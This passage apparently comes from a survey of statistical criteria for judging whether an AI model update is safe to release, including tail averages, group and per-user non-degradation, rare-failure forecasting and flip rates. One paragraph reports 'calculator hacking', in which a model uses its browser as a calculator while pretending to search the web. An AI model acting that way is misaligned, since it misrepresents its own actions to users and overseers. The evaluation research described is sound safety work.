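| Update 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

At 20% only Update 1 fails. Update 4 passes comfortably although it lowers the overall average, because none of its losses falls in the tail. Update 1 fails at 10% and 20%, ties with the old policy at 30% and 40%, and passes above that. Update 4 fails only above 60%. Between 30% and 60% all five pass. (Passing at every level is second-order dominance.)

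A developer who has already seen these scores could therefore get Update 1 approved by choosing 30%, or block it by choosing 20%. Someone should fix the level before the tests, as with the margin in a drug trial. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) treats such thresholds as institutional decisions rather than objective truths, and calls for evaluators to examine how small changes in them alter which policies pass. The developer gains from a release, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient level. A regulator or insurer that has to answer for the harm is better placed to set it.

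The right size for the tail depends on how rare the feared failure is. Suppose the worst 5% of answers are mostly mediocre and score 4, but one answer in 10,000 overall is a disaster and scores 0. The tail average is then 3.99. If an update makes disasters ten times as common but raises the mediocre answers to 4.1, the tail average rises to 4.02 and the update passes. A developer who worries about disasters this rare needs a much smaller tail or a separate limit on how often they happen.

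Under Duffey's rule, a policy is admissible if its probability of breaking a constraint and its CVaR are each below a limit. The organization chooses the admissible policy with the highest expected score. If the only limit is the ten users' old tail average at 20%, the organization chooses Update 3.

### A tail of users, runs or worlds

The formula works on any list of outcomes, and the choice of list determines whom it protects. If the list contains each user's expected score, the tail consists of the users whom the system serves worst, who may be different people before and after an update. The two lowest scores belong to A1 and B1 under the old policy and to B1 and B2 under Update 3, but the tail average is 2.5 both times. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the tail of the changes in each task's expected score, counting both gains and losses. This also limits how much a large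 enough group can lose.

Measuring tail risk over repeated runs protects against unreliability. The user's old system always scored 6, while the new one scores 10 in 60% of runs and 0 in the other 40%. The expected score is still 6, but the average of the worst 20% of runs falls from 6 to 0.

Tests that take one answer per question miss this tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they first took one answer, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers.

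| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request is run once, but over many runs Llama gives a harmful answer to about ten percentage points more of the requests. Tests also need to vary the wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, without trying to trick the model being tested, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

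A list of single answers doesn't show whether failures hit everyone at once. Suppose one policy gives 1% of its users a useless answer every day, while another works perfectly for 99 days and gives everyone a useless answer on the hundredth. Over 100 days, their lists look the same. A hospital that can work around a few bad answers, but not a whole day of them, needs to compare the policies' average results on their worst days. More generally, it needs to compare them over the tail of possible worlds, meaning the worst of the conditions under which they might be used.

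Duffey's worked example concerns this kind of tail. A simulated system runs for 20 steps and starts in a normal state. At each step it has a 2% chance of switching permanently to an adverse state. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points per adverse step, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 points once, when the adverse state begins. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. Duffey simulated each policy 200,000 times:

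| Policy | Average total | Average of the worst 5% | Runs that break the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | −47.4 | 7.8% |
| Cautious | 8.87 | −37.6 | 2.0% |

The averages are nearly equal, but the aggressive policy breaks the constraint almost four times as often. The cautious policy breaks it only if the adverse state begins at the first step, while the aggressive policy breaks it if that state begins at any of the first four.

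In this constructed example, the extra 0.2 points per normal step add about 3.3 points over a run and the penalty subtracts about 3.3 points on average, so the two roughly cancel by design. The example shows that policies with similar averages can have very different tails, but not that real updates often differ this way. With no margin, the average criterion would also reject a switch from the cautious policy to the aggressive one, because the average falls by 0.12. With a margin of 0.2, it would accept the switch even though the worst 5% of runs get almost 10 points worse.

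### How much evidence a tail needs

Out of 1,000 test tasks, only 50 are in the worst 5%, and the other 950 do little except show where the tail begins. Cai and colleagues show that the error in an estimated tail average shrinks roughly with the square root of nα, where n is the number of outcomes and α is the fraction of them in the tail, while the error in an ordinary average shrinks with the square root of n. The same precision therefore takes about 1/α times as much data: five times as much for the worst 20%, 20 times for the worst 5% and 1,000 times for the worst 0.1%. They also prove that no estimation method can avoid this factor in the worst case. A tester may need less data if the scores within the tail are close together.

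Noise also makes a tail over users look worse than it is. Suppose every user's true expected score is 6, but a tester estimates each one from a few runs, with a standard error of one point. The worst 20% of the estimates will average about 4.6 because those users had the unluckiest runs. If the tester gives the new policy fewer runs per user than the old one, the new policy's tail will look worse even if the two policies are identical.

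When a test finds no failures, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing that it is rarer than 1 in a billion takes about three billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times if more than a billion people run agents continuously.

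Comparing two policies is harder still. If the old policy fails once in a million trials and the new one once in 20,000, the new one fails 50 times as often. But it has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can make better use of limited tests by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count each kind of misbehaviour, and its rate is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model.

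In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results from real use. They also tested the method on earlier releases. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the right direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these behaviours. On those, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5.

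The forecasts did less well against the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, mainly because many rates had hardly moved. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which OpenAI can probably reduce. But a test whose forecasts can be wrong by a factor of 21 is not yet enough on its own to justify approving an update.

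OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so testers have to extrapolate to estimate how often they occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's chance p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when a typical answer looks harmless. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach them. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests these points should lie close to a straight line, which the tester can extend.

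Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.06% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1.1% chance. The scores are about −2 and −1.5, so a tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. Extending the line gives scores of −1 for one query in 10,000 and −0.5 for one in 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 7% and 19%. A large enough deployment would probably include queries that dangerous, even though the test contained none close to it.

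Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst one among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were this close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but less useful for comparing two policies, because if each forecast may be off by a factor of ten, their ratio may be off by a factor of 100.

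Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain that such forecasts usually come out too high, which is the safer direction. They can come out too low if real use includes a rare kind of input on which the model fails badly and the test set contains none of it. Testers especially want to catch updates that introduce this kind of weakness, so the forecast is least reliable when developers need it most. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained small models to fail more predictably, which improved the forecasts without harming the models' main abilities. They note, however, that predictable failures are not necessarily rare.

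Measuring each query's chance of failure directly can take thousands of answers. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then reweights them, as HCPI does with its records. With it, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Iterative Unalignment* warns that the estimate can be unreliable if the substitute model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces. A tester who reuses a substitute model built for the old policy therefore risks missing failures that only the new policy has. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that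 seem likely to end in the rare failure.

### When chance in the data picks the policy

Limited data can make the tail worse even if every policy a developer might choose has an equally good tail. Besbes and Rieger call the added risk the sample-risk premium. Suppose policy P always scores 4, while policy Q scores 0 on 10% of uses, 8 on another 10% and 10 on the rest. Both have a worst-20% average of 4. Now suppose many developers choose between P and Q, and chance differences in their test data lead half to P and half to Q. Across all their users, 5% of uses score 0 and the next-worst 15% score 4, so the worst 20% averages 3.

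With ordinary averages this premium doesn't exist, because the average over all the developers is the average of their averages. With tails it can be most of the problem. Besbes and Rieger compared the common method of choosing whatever did best on past data with a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities. In their numerical examples, the premium accounted for about 74% to 97% of the method's shortfall. Their examples involve choosing a single number, such as how much stock to order, so the percentages may not carry over to AI systems.

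The premium is zero if the data cannot change the choice, as when a developer keeps the old policy. The premium matters to an insurer who covers many developers, because the insurer pays for the worst outcomes across all of them. A user who already knows which policy is running and cares only about that one can ignore it.

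## No worse for any group of users

A tail average can stay the same while the people in the tail change, as it does under Update 3. Group non-degradation registers such a change because it follows named groups. For each group G on a list drawn up in advance, it requires

J(new, G) ≥ J(old, G),

where J(π, G) is the policy's average score over the users or tasks in G. If the developer permits a margin, it can differ between groups.

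These are the averages for the ten users. The last column treats A's two best-served users, A5 and A6, as a separate group.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap between A and B | A5 and A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| Update 1 | 7.00 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 9.5 |
| Update 2 | 6.17 | 5.25 | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| Update 3 | 7.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 9.5 |
| Update 4 | 5.67 | 4.50 | 1.17 | 7.5 |
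| Update 5 | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 8.5 |

If the groups are A and B and there is no margin, Updates 1, 2 and 5 pass. Update 3 fails because group B falls from 5 to 4, and Update 4 fails for both groups.

### Each group against its own past

Much of the research on fairness between groups instead uses the requirement that groups get equally good results. The two requirements often conflict. Only Update 2 narrows the gap between A and B, so a rule against widening it would also reject Updates 1 and 5, which lower neither group's average. An update that cut A's average from 6 to 5 and left B's unchanged would close the gap without helping anyone.

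Blum and Lykouris (2019) argue in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* that equality is the wrong aim when every group wants accurate results. If a hospital has too little data to diagnose a minority well, a rule requiring equal accuracy could lead it to treat the majority worse on purpose.

Language models can improve for every group while the gaps between groups grow. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four open models to answer opinion questions as members of 13 US demographic groups would, with a separate version for each group. The score was the share of questions on which the model preferred the group's most common survey answer. With the best of three methods, every group's score rose, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status, though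 the widening was statistically clear only for political leaning, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. Because the groups didn't share a model, the experiment doesn't show how gains from a single shared update would be distributed.

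Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter until 2023, with and without shared updates. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups, but the gap between them remained.

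Gaps between groups can be misleading, as they were for the same model. Without updates, its predicted risks grew less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Updating helped men more and widened the gap again, so a hospital that looked only at gaps might have preferred the model without updates.

A group's "own past" should mean the old model's results for that group on the same tasks as the new model, not its scores from years ago, because the old model's accuracy changed as patients and practices changed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, use this paired design to study how well an audit can measure a change in the gap between groups. They find that measuring the gap as an absolute value introduces a bias. Even when a model is equally accurate for two groups, chance will put one ahead in almost any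 sample, so the measured gap is nearly always above zero. In one of their examples, the old model is right for 50% of both groups and the update is right for 50% of one and 55% of the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second, the audit will on average show growth of only about 3 points because it overstates the old gap by about 2, and averaging the results of ten such audits reduces the random variation but not this bias.

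A group's own change involves no absolute value, so its estimate is free of this bias. This is a practical reason to prefer a non-degradation rule to one about gaps. Ceross and Zhu want auditors to report each group's change alongside the gap and to state a margin. They also warn against judging an audit method by how often it reaches a verdict. In 2,000 simulated audits, changing how they constructed the confidence intervals, but not their width, raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43.

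### The choice of groups

Update 2 passes for groups A and B but fails if A5 and A6 count as a group, because their average falls from 8.5 to 7.5. Update 1 fails if the two worst-served users, A1 and B1, form a group, because their average falls from 2.5 to 2. The choice of groups is therefore part of the criterion. The criterion is the same as the average criterion if the only group is "all users", and the same as per-user non-degradation if every user is a group. Between these extremes, someone who has already seen the scores can often choose groups that produce the verdict they want, so the groups, like the margin, have to be chosen before the test.

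A developer who knows each user's change can also work out how large a group must be before it cannot lose on average, whoever is in it. To do this, the developer sorts the changes from the largest loss to the largest gain and keeps a running total. For Update 1 the sorted changes are −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the total reaches zero at the fourth user, so no group of four or more can lose on average. The total reaches zero at the ninth user for Update 2 and at the eighth for Update 3. Update 5 has no losses, so it is no worse for any group.

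### From averages, tails and spread to groups

Most developers don't know each user's change, but a limit on the overall amount of change already limits what a group can lose. Suppose the expected score on a task changes by at most δ on average, counting gains and losses alike. A group with a share w of the tasks can account for all of that change, so its own average change can be as large as

δ / w.

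If δ limits the average change to 0.02, a group that makes up 5% of users could still lose up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that used to solve 80% of this group's tasks could drop to 40%. To hold the group's loss to 0.02 by limiting the average change, the developer would have to set the limit at 0.001, which would rule out almost any useful update.

A limit on the tail average (CVaR) is much more effective. Cai and colleagues prove that if the largest changes, taken over a share α of the tasks, average at most δ, then the average change in every group with a share of at least α is also at most δ. Nobody has to name the groups or know who belongs to them. The proof starts from another way of writing the tail average of the changes X:

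CVaR = max over Z of E[X·Z], where the weights Z lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1.

E[X·Z] is largest when the full weight of 1/α is on the largest changes, and it then equals their average. Now take any group with share w ≥ α, and give each of its tasks the weight 1/w and all other tasks zero. These weights average 1, and none exceeds 1/α because w is at least α, so they are among the weights over which the maximum is taken. With these weights, E[X·Z] is the group's average change, so that average cannot exceed the CVaR, which is at most δ.

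Because X counts gains as well as losses, an update that greatly improved 5% of the tasks could break the limit. The same proof works if X counts gains as negative losses, and that version is better suited to judging an update.

The result covers only tasks at which the old agent succeeded, and a group's share is its share of those successes. This matters most for people whom the old agent served badly. Suppose a group brings 10% of all tasks, and the old agent solved 20% of them but 80% of everyone else's. The group then accounts for only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, of the successes, so a limit at the 5% level doesn't protect it. The proof doesn't depend on this restriction, so a developer who wants to protect such a group can apply the limit to all tasks. Cai and colleagues note that protecting groups using limited test data requires further guarantees about the estimates.

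Their third bound uses the spread of the gains and covers all tasks. If the average gain is μ and its standard deviation between tasks is σ, then every group with a share of at least w gains at least

μ − σ·√((1 − w)/w).

For groups of 10% or more, the square root is 3. With an average gain of 0.03, the spread must stay below 0.01 to guarantee that every such group gains. The bound is exact in the worst case. If one group makes up 10% of tasks and gains nothing, while the other 90% gain a thirtieth of a point each, the average is 0.03 and the spread is 0.01.

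Few real updates are that uniform. If 1% of tasks go from certain failure to certain success, the spread is about 0.1. Uneven gains also increase the spread, so the bound can allow for losses even when there are none. Update 5 raises A2 by a point and harms nobody, but its average gain of 0.1 and spread of 0.3 give a lower limit of −0.8 for a group of one user in ten. A developer can use the bound to approve an even update but shouldn't use it to reject an uneven one.

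### Bias bounties

Developers can also build group protection into the way they make updates. An early proposal came from Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, and a bias bounty would pay people who find a group that a model serves badly. It works as follows:

1. A participant submits two things: a rule that picks out a group, and a model that does better on that group than the current one.
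2. The organizer checks the claim on data set aside for the purpose. The group's share multiplied by its improvement has to exceed a threshold.
3. If the claim holds, the submitted model takes over for members of the group, and everyone else keeps the current model.
4. Groups can overlap, so a fix for young people may harm Black people, whom an earlier fix had helped. The organizer therefore checks every listed group against every earlier version. If an older version did clearly better on some group, members of that group go back to it. This repair may harm another group, so the check is repeated until it finds nothing.

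With high probability, no listed group's error rate then ever rises above its lowest level under any earlier version by more than ε divided by the group's share, where ε is the target precision. Each accepted change also lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε accepted changes.

Each group's baseline is the best version so far for that group, which is a stricter standard than the version now in use. But small groups get much less protection than large ones. With ε at 0.01, a group with half of the population may lose 2 percentage points, a group with 5% may lose 20, and a group with 1% may lose 100, which is no limit. At that precision, the formula also requires over a billion held-out examples for 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence.

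Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method with far less data, on US census records from four states and 11 groups defined by race, sex and age. They started with a deliberately crude model. Once a group was on the list, its error on the test data did not rise. Repairs were common, so the fourth step was needed. The method did not protect groups that were not yet on the list. When the Oregon income model was fixed for young and middle-aged people, its error rose markedly for Native people, who had not yet been added.

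Globus-Harris and colleagues also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 steps. The first two steps, which introduced separate models for men and women, accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The last step applied to fewer than one person in a thousand. The trial left out the safeguard against overfitting to the held-out data, so some of the small later gains may have been luck. They also point out that no bounty of this kind can find a problem that doesn't show up in the data, as can happen when a group is missing from the data or the members included are untypical.

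The score also has to suit overlapping groups, because some scores make it impossible to give each group its best result. Blum and Lykouris prove this for the average of the share of true cases a model misses and the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. Suppose ten people belong to both of two groups, five are true cases, and nobody can tell which. The first group also has 95 obvious non-cases, and the second has 95 obvious cases. If the model flags all ten, the first group's average error is 2.5% and the second's is 50%. If it flags none, the figures swap. Flagging some at random doesn't help, because the two averages always add up to 52.5%. A plain count of mistakes avoids the conflict because each person counts equally in both groups, so either choice gives each group five mistakes. Blum and Lykouris show that a single system can then come close to the best available result for every group.

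### Training against the old model's losses

*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a method applied during training, whereas in a bias bounty outsiders repair a finished model. The method compares each group's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, with its loss under the old model, and focuses on the group with the worst difference. The usual method for protecting groups instead focuses on whichever group has the highest loss, and may make a well-served group worse off to help it.

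They tested this on three sets of images. Each old model was trained on 40% of the training data, and each new one on the same data plus the rest of the data for a single group. In all six settings, the worst-hit group lost less accuracy with their method than with ordinary retraining, though it always lost some. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the loss was 1.5 percentage points instead of 4.7. If the old model was itself trained to protect its worst group, a single update with ordinary retraining can undo that protection. On CelebA, such an update lowered one group's accuracy by an average of 48.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the new method.

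Both methods predate today's language models, and later work has developed parts of them. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues look for harmed groups that nobody has named. The user sets a minimum group size and a tolerance, and a single test checks whether any group above that size has lost more than the tolerance. In their example, a model is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. A 20-point drop in accuracy for a tenth of the patients could account for the whole difference. In their experiments, they used the groups they found to choose targeted corrections, which reduced the damage.

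The test compares one model in two settings, but a developer could use the same idea to compare two policies on the same users. It would then be good for detecting a loss, but finding none would be weak grounds for releasing the new policy, because the burden of proof is on whoever suspects a loss, as in an ordinary significance test.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The standard method judges each answer against others generated at the same time, which works poorly when users want different things. The new version judges each answer against the past rewards of the user's own preference group, and it learned faster and reached higher rewards than the standard method. However, it changes only how the training signal is calculated and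 has no final test that restores the old model if a group is worse off.

### Testing twenty groups

Suppose a developer tests an update on 20 groups of users and approves it only if it passes for every group. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20. To have a 90% chance overall, it needs a 99.5% chance on each test, which takes about twice as many tasks per group. The problem is smaller when groups overlap, because an update that passes for women and for the young will probably also pass for young women.

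The usual correction for multiple testing, a stricter standard for each test, isn't needed when an update must pass a test for every group, and it would block more harmless updates. An update that harms one group beyond the margin can pass only if that group's own test misses the harm, and adding 19 other tests doesn't make that more likely. A correction is useful if the developer instead blocks an update only when some group shows a significant loss. With a 5% false-alarm rate per group, 20 independent tests would block a harmless update 64% of the time. Correcting for this reduces false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect.

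A random sample provides too few tasks from small groups. The earlier example needed about 2,800 tasks per policy to test a margin of 3 points. To get that many from a group with 1% of the users, a random sample would need 280,000 tasks. Sampling each group separately takes far fewer. When that isn't possible, some groups drop out of the analysis. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients by race, although they had nearly 20,000 later operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients and over 11,000 on Native Americans. Over 39 quarters, that is about 500 and 300 operations per quarter, with about five and three deaths at a mortality rate of 1%.

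One response is to give small groups wider margins, as in the bias bounty. This makes the test easier to pass, but it exposes people in those groups to larger losses because the groups are small. The margin should depend on how much loss is tolerable. If the data can't establish that a group's loss is smaller than the margin, the developer should report the group as untested.

Another response is pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group's own data are less precise. Suppose a small group appears to lose 6 points, with a standard error of 4, while users as a whole gain 1. If true changes typically differ between groups by about 2 points, the group's own result gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is a loss of only 0.4. That estimate is reasonable for a typical group, but if the update broke support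 for the one language this group speaks, pooling hides the loss that the test was meant to find.

Some updates can be checked with few labelled results, because a group can't lose accuracy on tasks where the old and new policies give the same answer. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a test on this idea and applies it to eleven kinds of update, including some to language models. Realistic harmless updates hardly ever changed an answer. The test concerns the average over all tasks, but it is worth also counting disagreements within each group, because two policies that disagree on 0.5% of all tasks could disagree on 10% of the tasks from a group that accounts for 5% of the total. Comparing answers this way suits classification and multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers nearly always differ in wording, so someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

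All of these tests require the developer to know who belongs to which group, and a chatbot's developer often doesn't. Guessing from names or writing style puts some people in the wrong group, which makes differences between groups look smaller. Suppose a group of 5% loses 10 points while everyone else gains 1, and a classifier correctly sorts 90% of members and 90% of non-members. Only about a third of the people it places in the group belong there, so the measured loss is 2.5 points instead of 10. With a margin of 3 points, the update might well pass. The developer can avoid guessing by limiting the losses among the users or tasks that lose the most, but must then measure each user's or task's change well enough to identify them.

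### When one group blocks a gain for others

The main objection to group non-degradation is that a small group can prevent a large improvement for everyone else. If 99% of users would gain a full point and 1% would lose a tenth of a point, the criterion with no margin rejects the update. A5 and A6 can also block Update 2, although they are already the best-served users in the example. Whether they should be able to is a moral question. A longer list of groups makes such vetoes more common.

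But the conflict often exists only because everyone has to get the same policy. Update 3 raises the score of every user in group A. If the developer installs it for A and keeps the old policy for B, the average rises from 5.6 to 6.4, which equals the best of the five updates, without lowering any user's score. Giving B Update 1 instead raises the average to 6.6, and still no user's score falls. A bias bounty also gives groups different policies when it returns one group to an older version, which is why Globus-Harris and colleagues can say that their method involves no trade-off between groups.

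Using different models for different groups has drawbacks. The developer has to run and maintain several models and identify which group each user belongs to. Sorting people by race or sex may be unlawful or unwelcome, even when it protects them. Sorting requests by language or type of task is usually less of a problem. Group B may also be left with an ageing model while group A gets newer ones. If B keeps the old policy, the gap between the two groups' averages grows from 1 to 2.33.

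A developer who can't separate the groups has to rely on a margin. With a margin of 0.2, the update that leaves 1% of users a tenth of a point worse off would pass, but Update 3, which leaves group B a full point worse off, would still fail.

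## No worse for any single user or task

If every user counts as a separate group, group non-degradation becomes per-user non-degradation, the strictest of the five criteria:

V(new, u) ≥ V(old, u) for every user u,

where V(π, u) is user u's expected score under policy π. Economists call a change that meets this condition and helps at least one person a Pareto improvement.

Of the ten-user updates, only Update 5 passes. Scores fall for one user under Update 1, for two under Update 2, for three under Update 3 and for seven under Update 4. Four of the updates raise the average score, and Update 5 raises it the least, by 0.1.

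With no margin, an update that passes this test also passes the others, including first-order dominance, because pairing each user's old score with their new one gives the loss-free pairing that Strassen's theorem requires. Allowing a margin for each user makes the test much weaker, because many users can lose at once. If each user may lose up to one point, Update 4 passes even though it lowers the average by 0.4.

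The best argument for requiring an update to be no worse for any single user is that it compares each person only with themselves, so nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But a loss to one user is then enough to block an improvement for everyone else, and in a large population somebody nearly always loses. If each user independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing from an update, the chance that nobody loses is 37% with 1,000 users and close to zero with 10,000. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the criterion would block practically every update. It is more useful for counting how many users lose than for deciding whether to approve an update.

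### Broken tasks behind a rising total

The same idea applies to tasks. A negative flip is a task that the old policy got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, writes L for the share of all tasks that flip negatively and F for the share that flip positively. Then

change in accuracy = F − L.

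Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. L, the share of tasks that the old policy solved and the new one fails, can lie anywhere from 0 to 16%. It is 0 if the update fixed 4% of the tasks and broke none. It is 16% if the old policy solved every task that the new one fails, in which case the update also fixed the whole 20% that used to fail. If success under the two policies were independent, L would be 0.80 × 0.16, or 12.8%.

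Published flip rates also have different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of tasks the old model solved. If the old model solved 80% of all tasks and the update breaks 4% of all tasks, the flip rate is 5%.

Small net changes often hide many flips. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one AI model rewrite the prompts of another, whose weights stayed the same. On 49 questions about hearsay evidence, one rewritten prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so a net change of one question hid 17 flips. In five of their nine settings, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. They also cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after updates to commercial models that detect toxic language. *RAGFlip*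 (2026) studies the flips that can also occur when the search component that finds documents for a model is replaced.

A flip needn't mean the model has lost an ability. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the model had never really checked for primes and that its default answer had changed from "yes" to "no". If so, a test on numbers that aren't prime would have shown a large improvement. People who asked about primes were still worse off.

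### Telling a change from a lucky run

A tester can count flips by giving both versions the same test prompts. But if each version solves a task half the time, running each once will produce a negative flip in a quarter of comparisons, even though nothing has changed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with this by borrowing the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it helps therapists decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For a test question it is

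RCI = (new share of correct runs − old share of correct runs) / standard error of the difference.

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, repeating each question ten times. He excluded questions on which both versions' accuracy was at the floor or ceiling.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
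| Accuracy on all 2,000 questions | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions left to analyse | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 34% | 47% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 28% | 39% |
| Median shift where there was a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were thus the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Llama got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen did the same in law, so a law student could have been worse off with the Qwen model that scored higher overall.

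These counts are probably too high. Cacioli uses one standard error for all questions, which for Llama makes a shift of two answers in ten "reliable". A question that both versions get right half the time would shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. The Llama totals are also inconsistent, since the shares in the table imply 591 changed questions but other figures in the paper are based on 426. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, Qwen's 254 deteriorations were no more than chance could produce. But that check seems to test mainly whether changes lean in one direction, because swapping two labels turns a deterioration into an improvement without changing its size.

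The large shifts are much harder to explain by noise. Even on the lower Llama total, about 300 of the 2,000 questions moved by at least four answers in ten, as did about 470 for Qwen. Noise alone would move a question that far at most about 12% of the time, and less often for most questions, because their answers vary much less between runs.

Cacioli also ran the usual quick test on the Llama pair, with one answer per question and the model always choosing the most probable next word. It missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. It flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, had not reliably changed. (The abstract gives this figure as 25% of the unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those.) Some of the disagreement may come from the temperature setting, because a model that always picks the most probable word behaves differently from one that samples.

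### When each person sees only one version

In a live trial, each user gets either the old version or the new one. If a student fails an exam after using the new tutor, nobody can observe whether they would have passed with the old one. Letting the student try both in turn doesn't settle it, because the student, unlike a model given the same prompt twice, will have learned something from the first tutor.

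Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much such a trial can reveal. If outcomes are simply good or bad, the share of people harmed lies between

max(0, old success rate − new success rate) and min(old success rate, 1 − new success rate).

If the success rate rises from 80% to 84%, the limits on the share of users made worse off are again 0 and 16%. A bigger trial gives more precise success rates but doesn't close the gap between these limits. Kallus proves that the exact share can be known only if, for practically every kind of user, the outcome is certain under one of the two versions.

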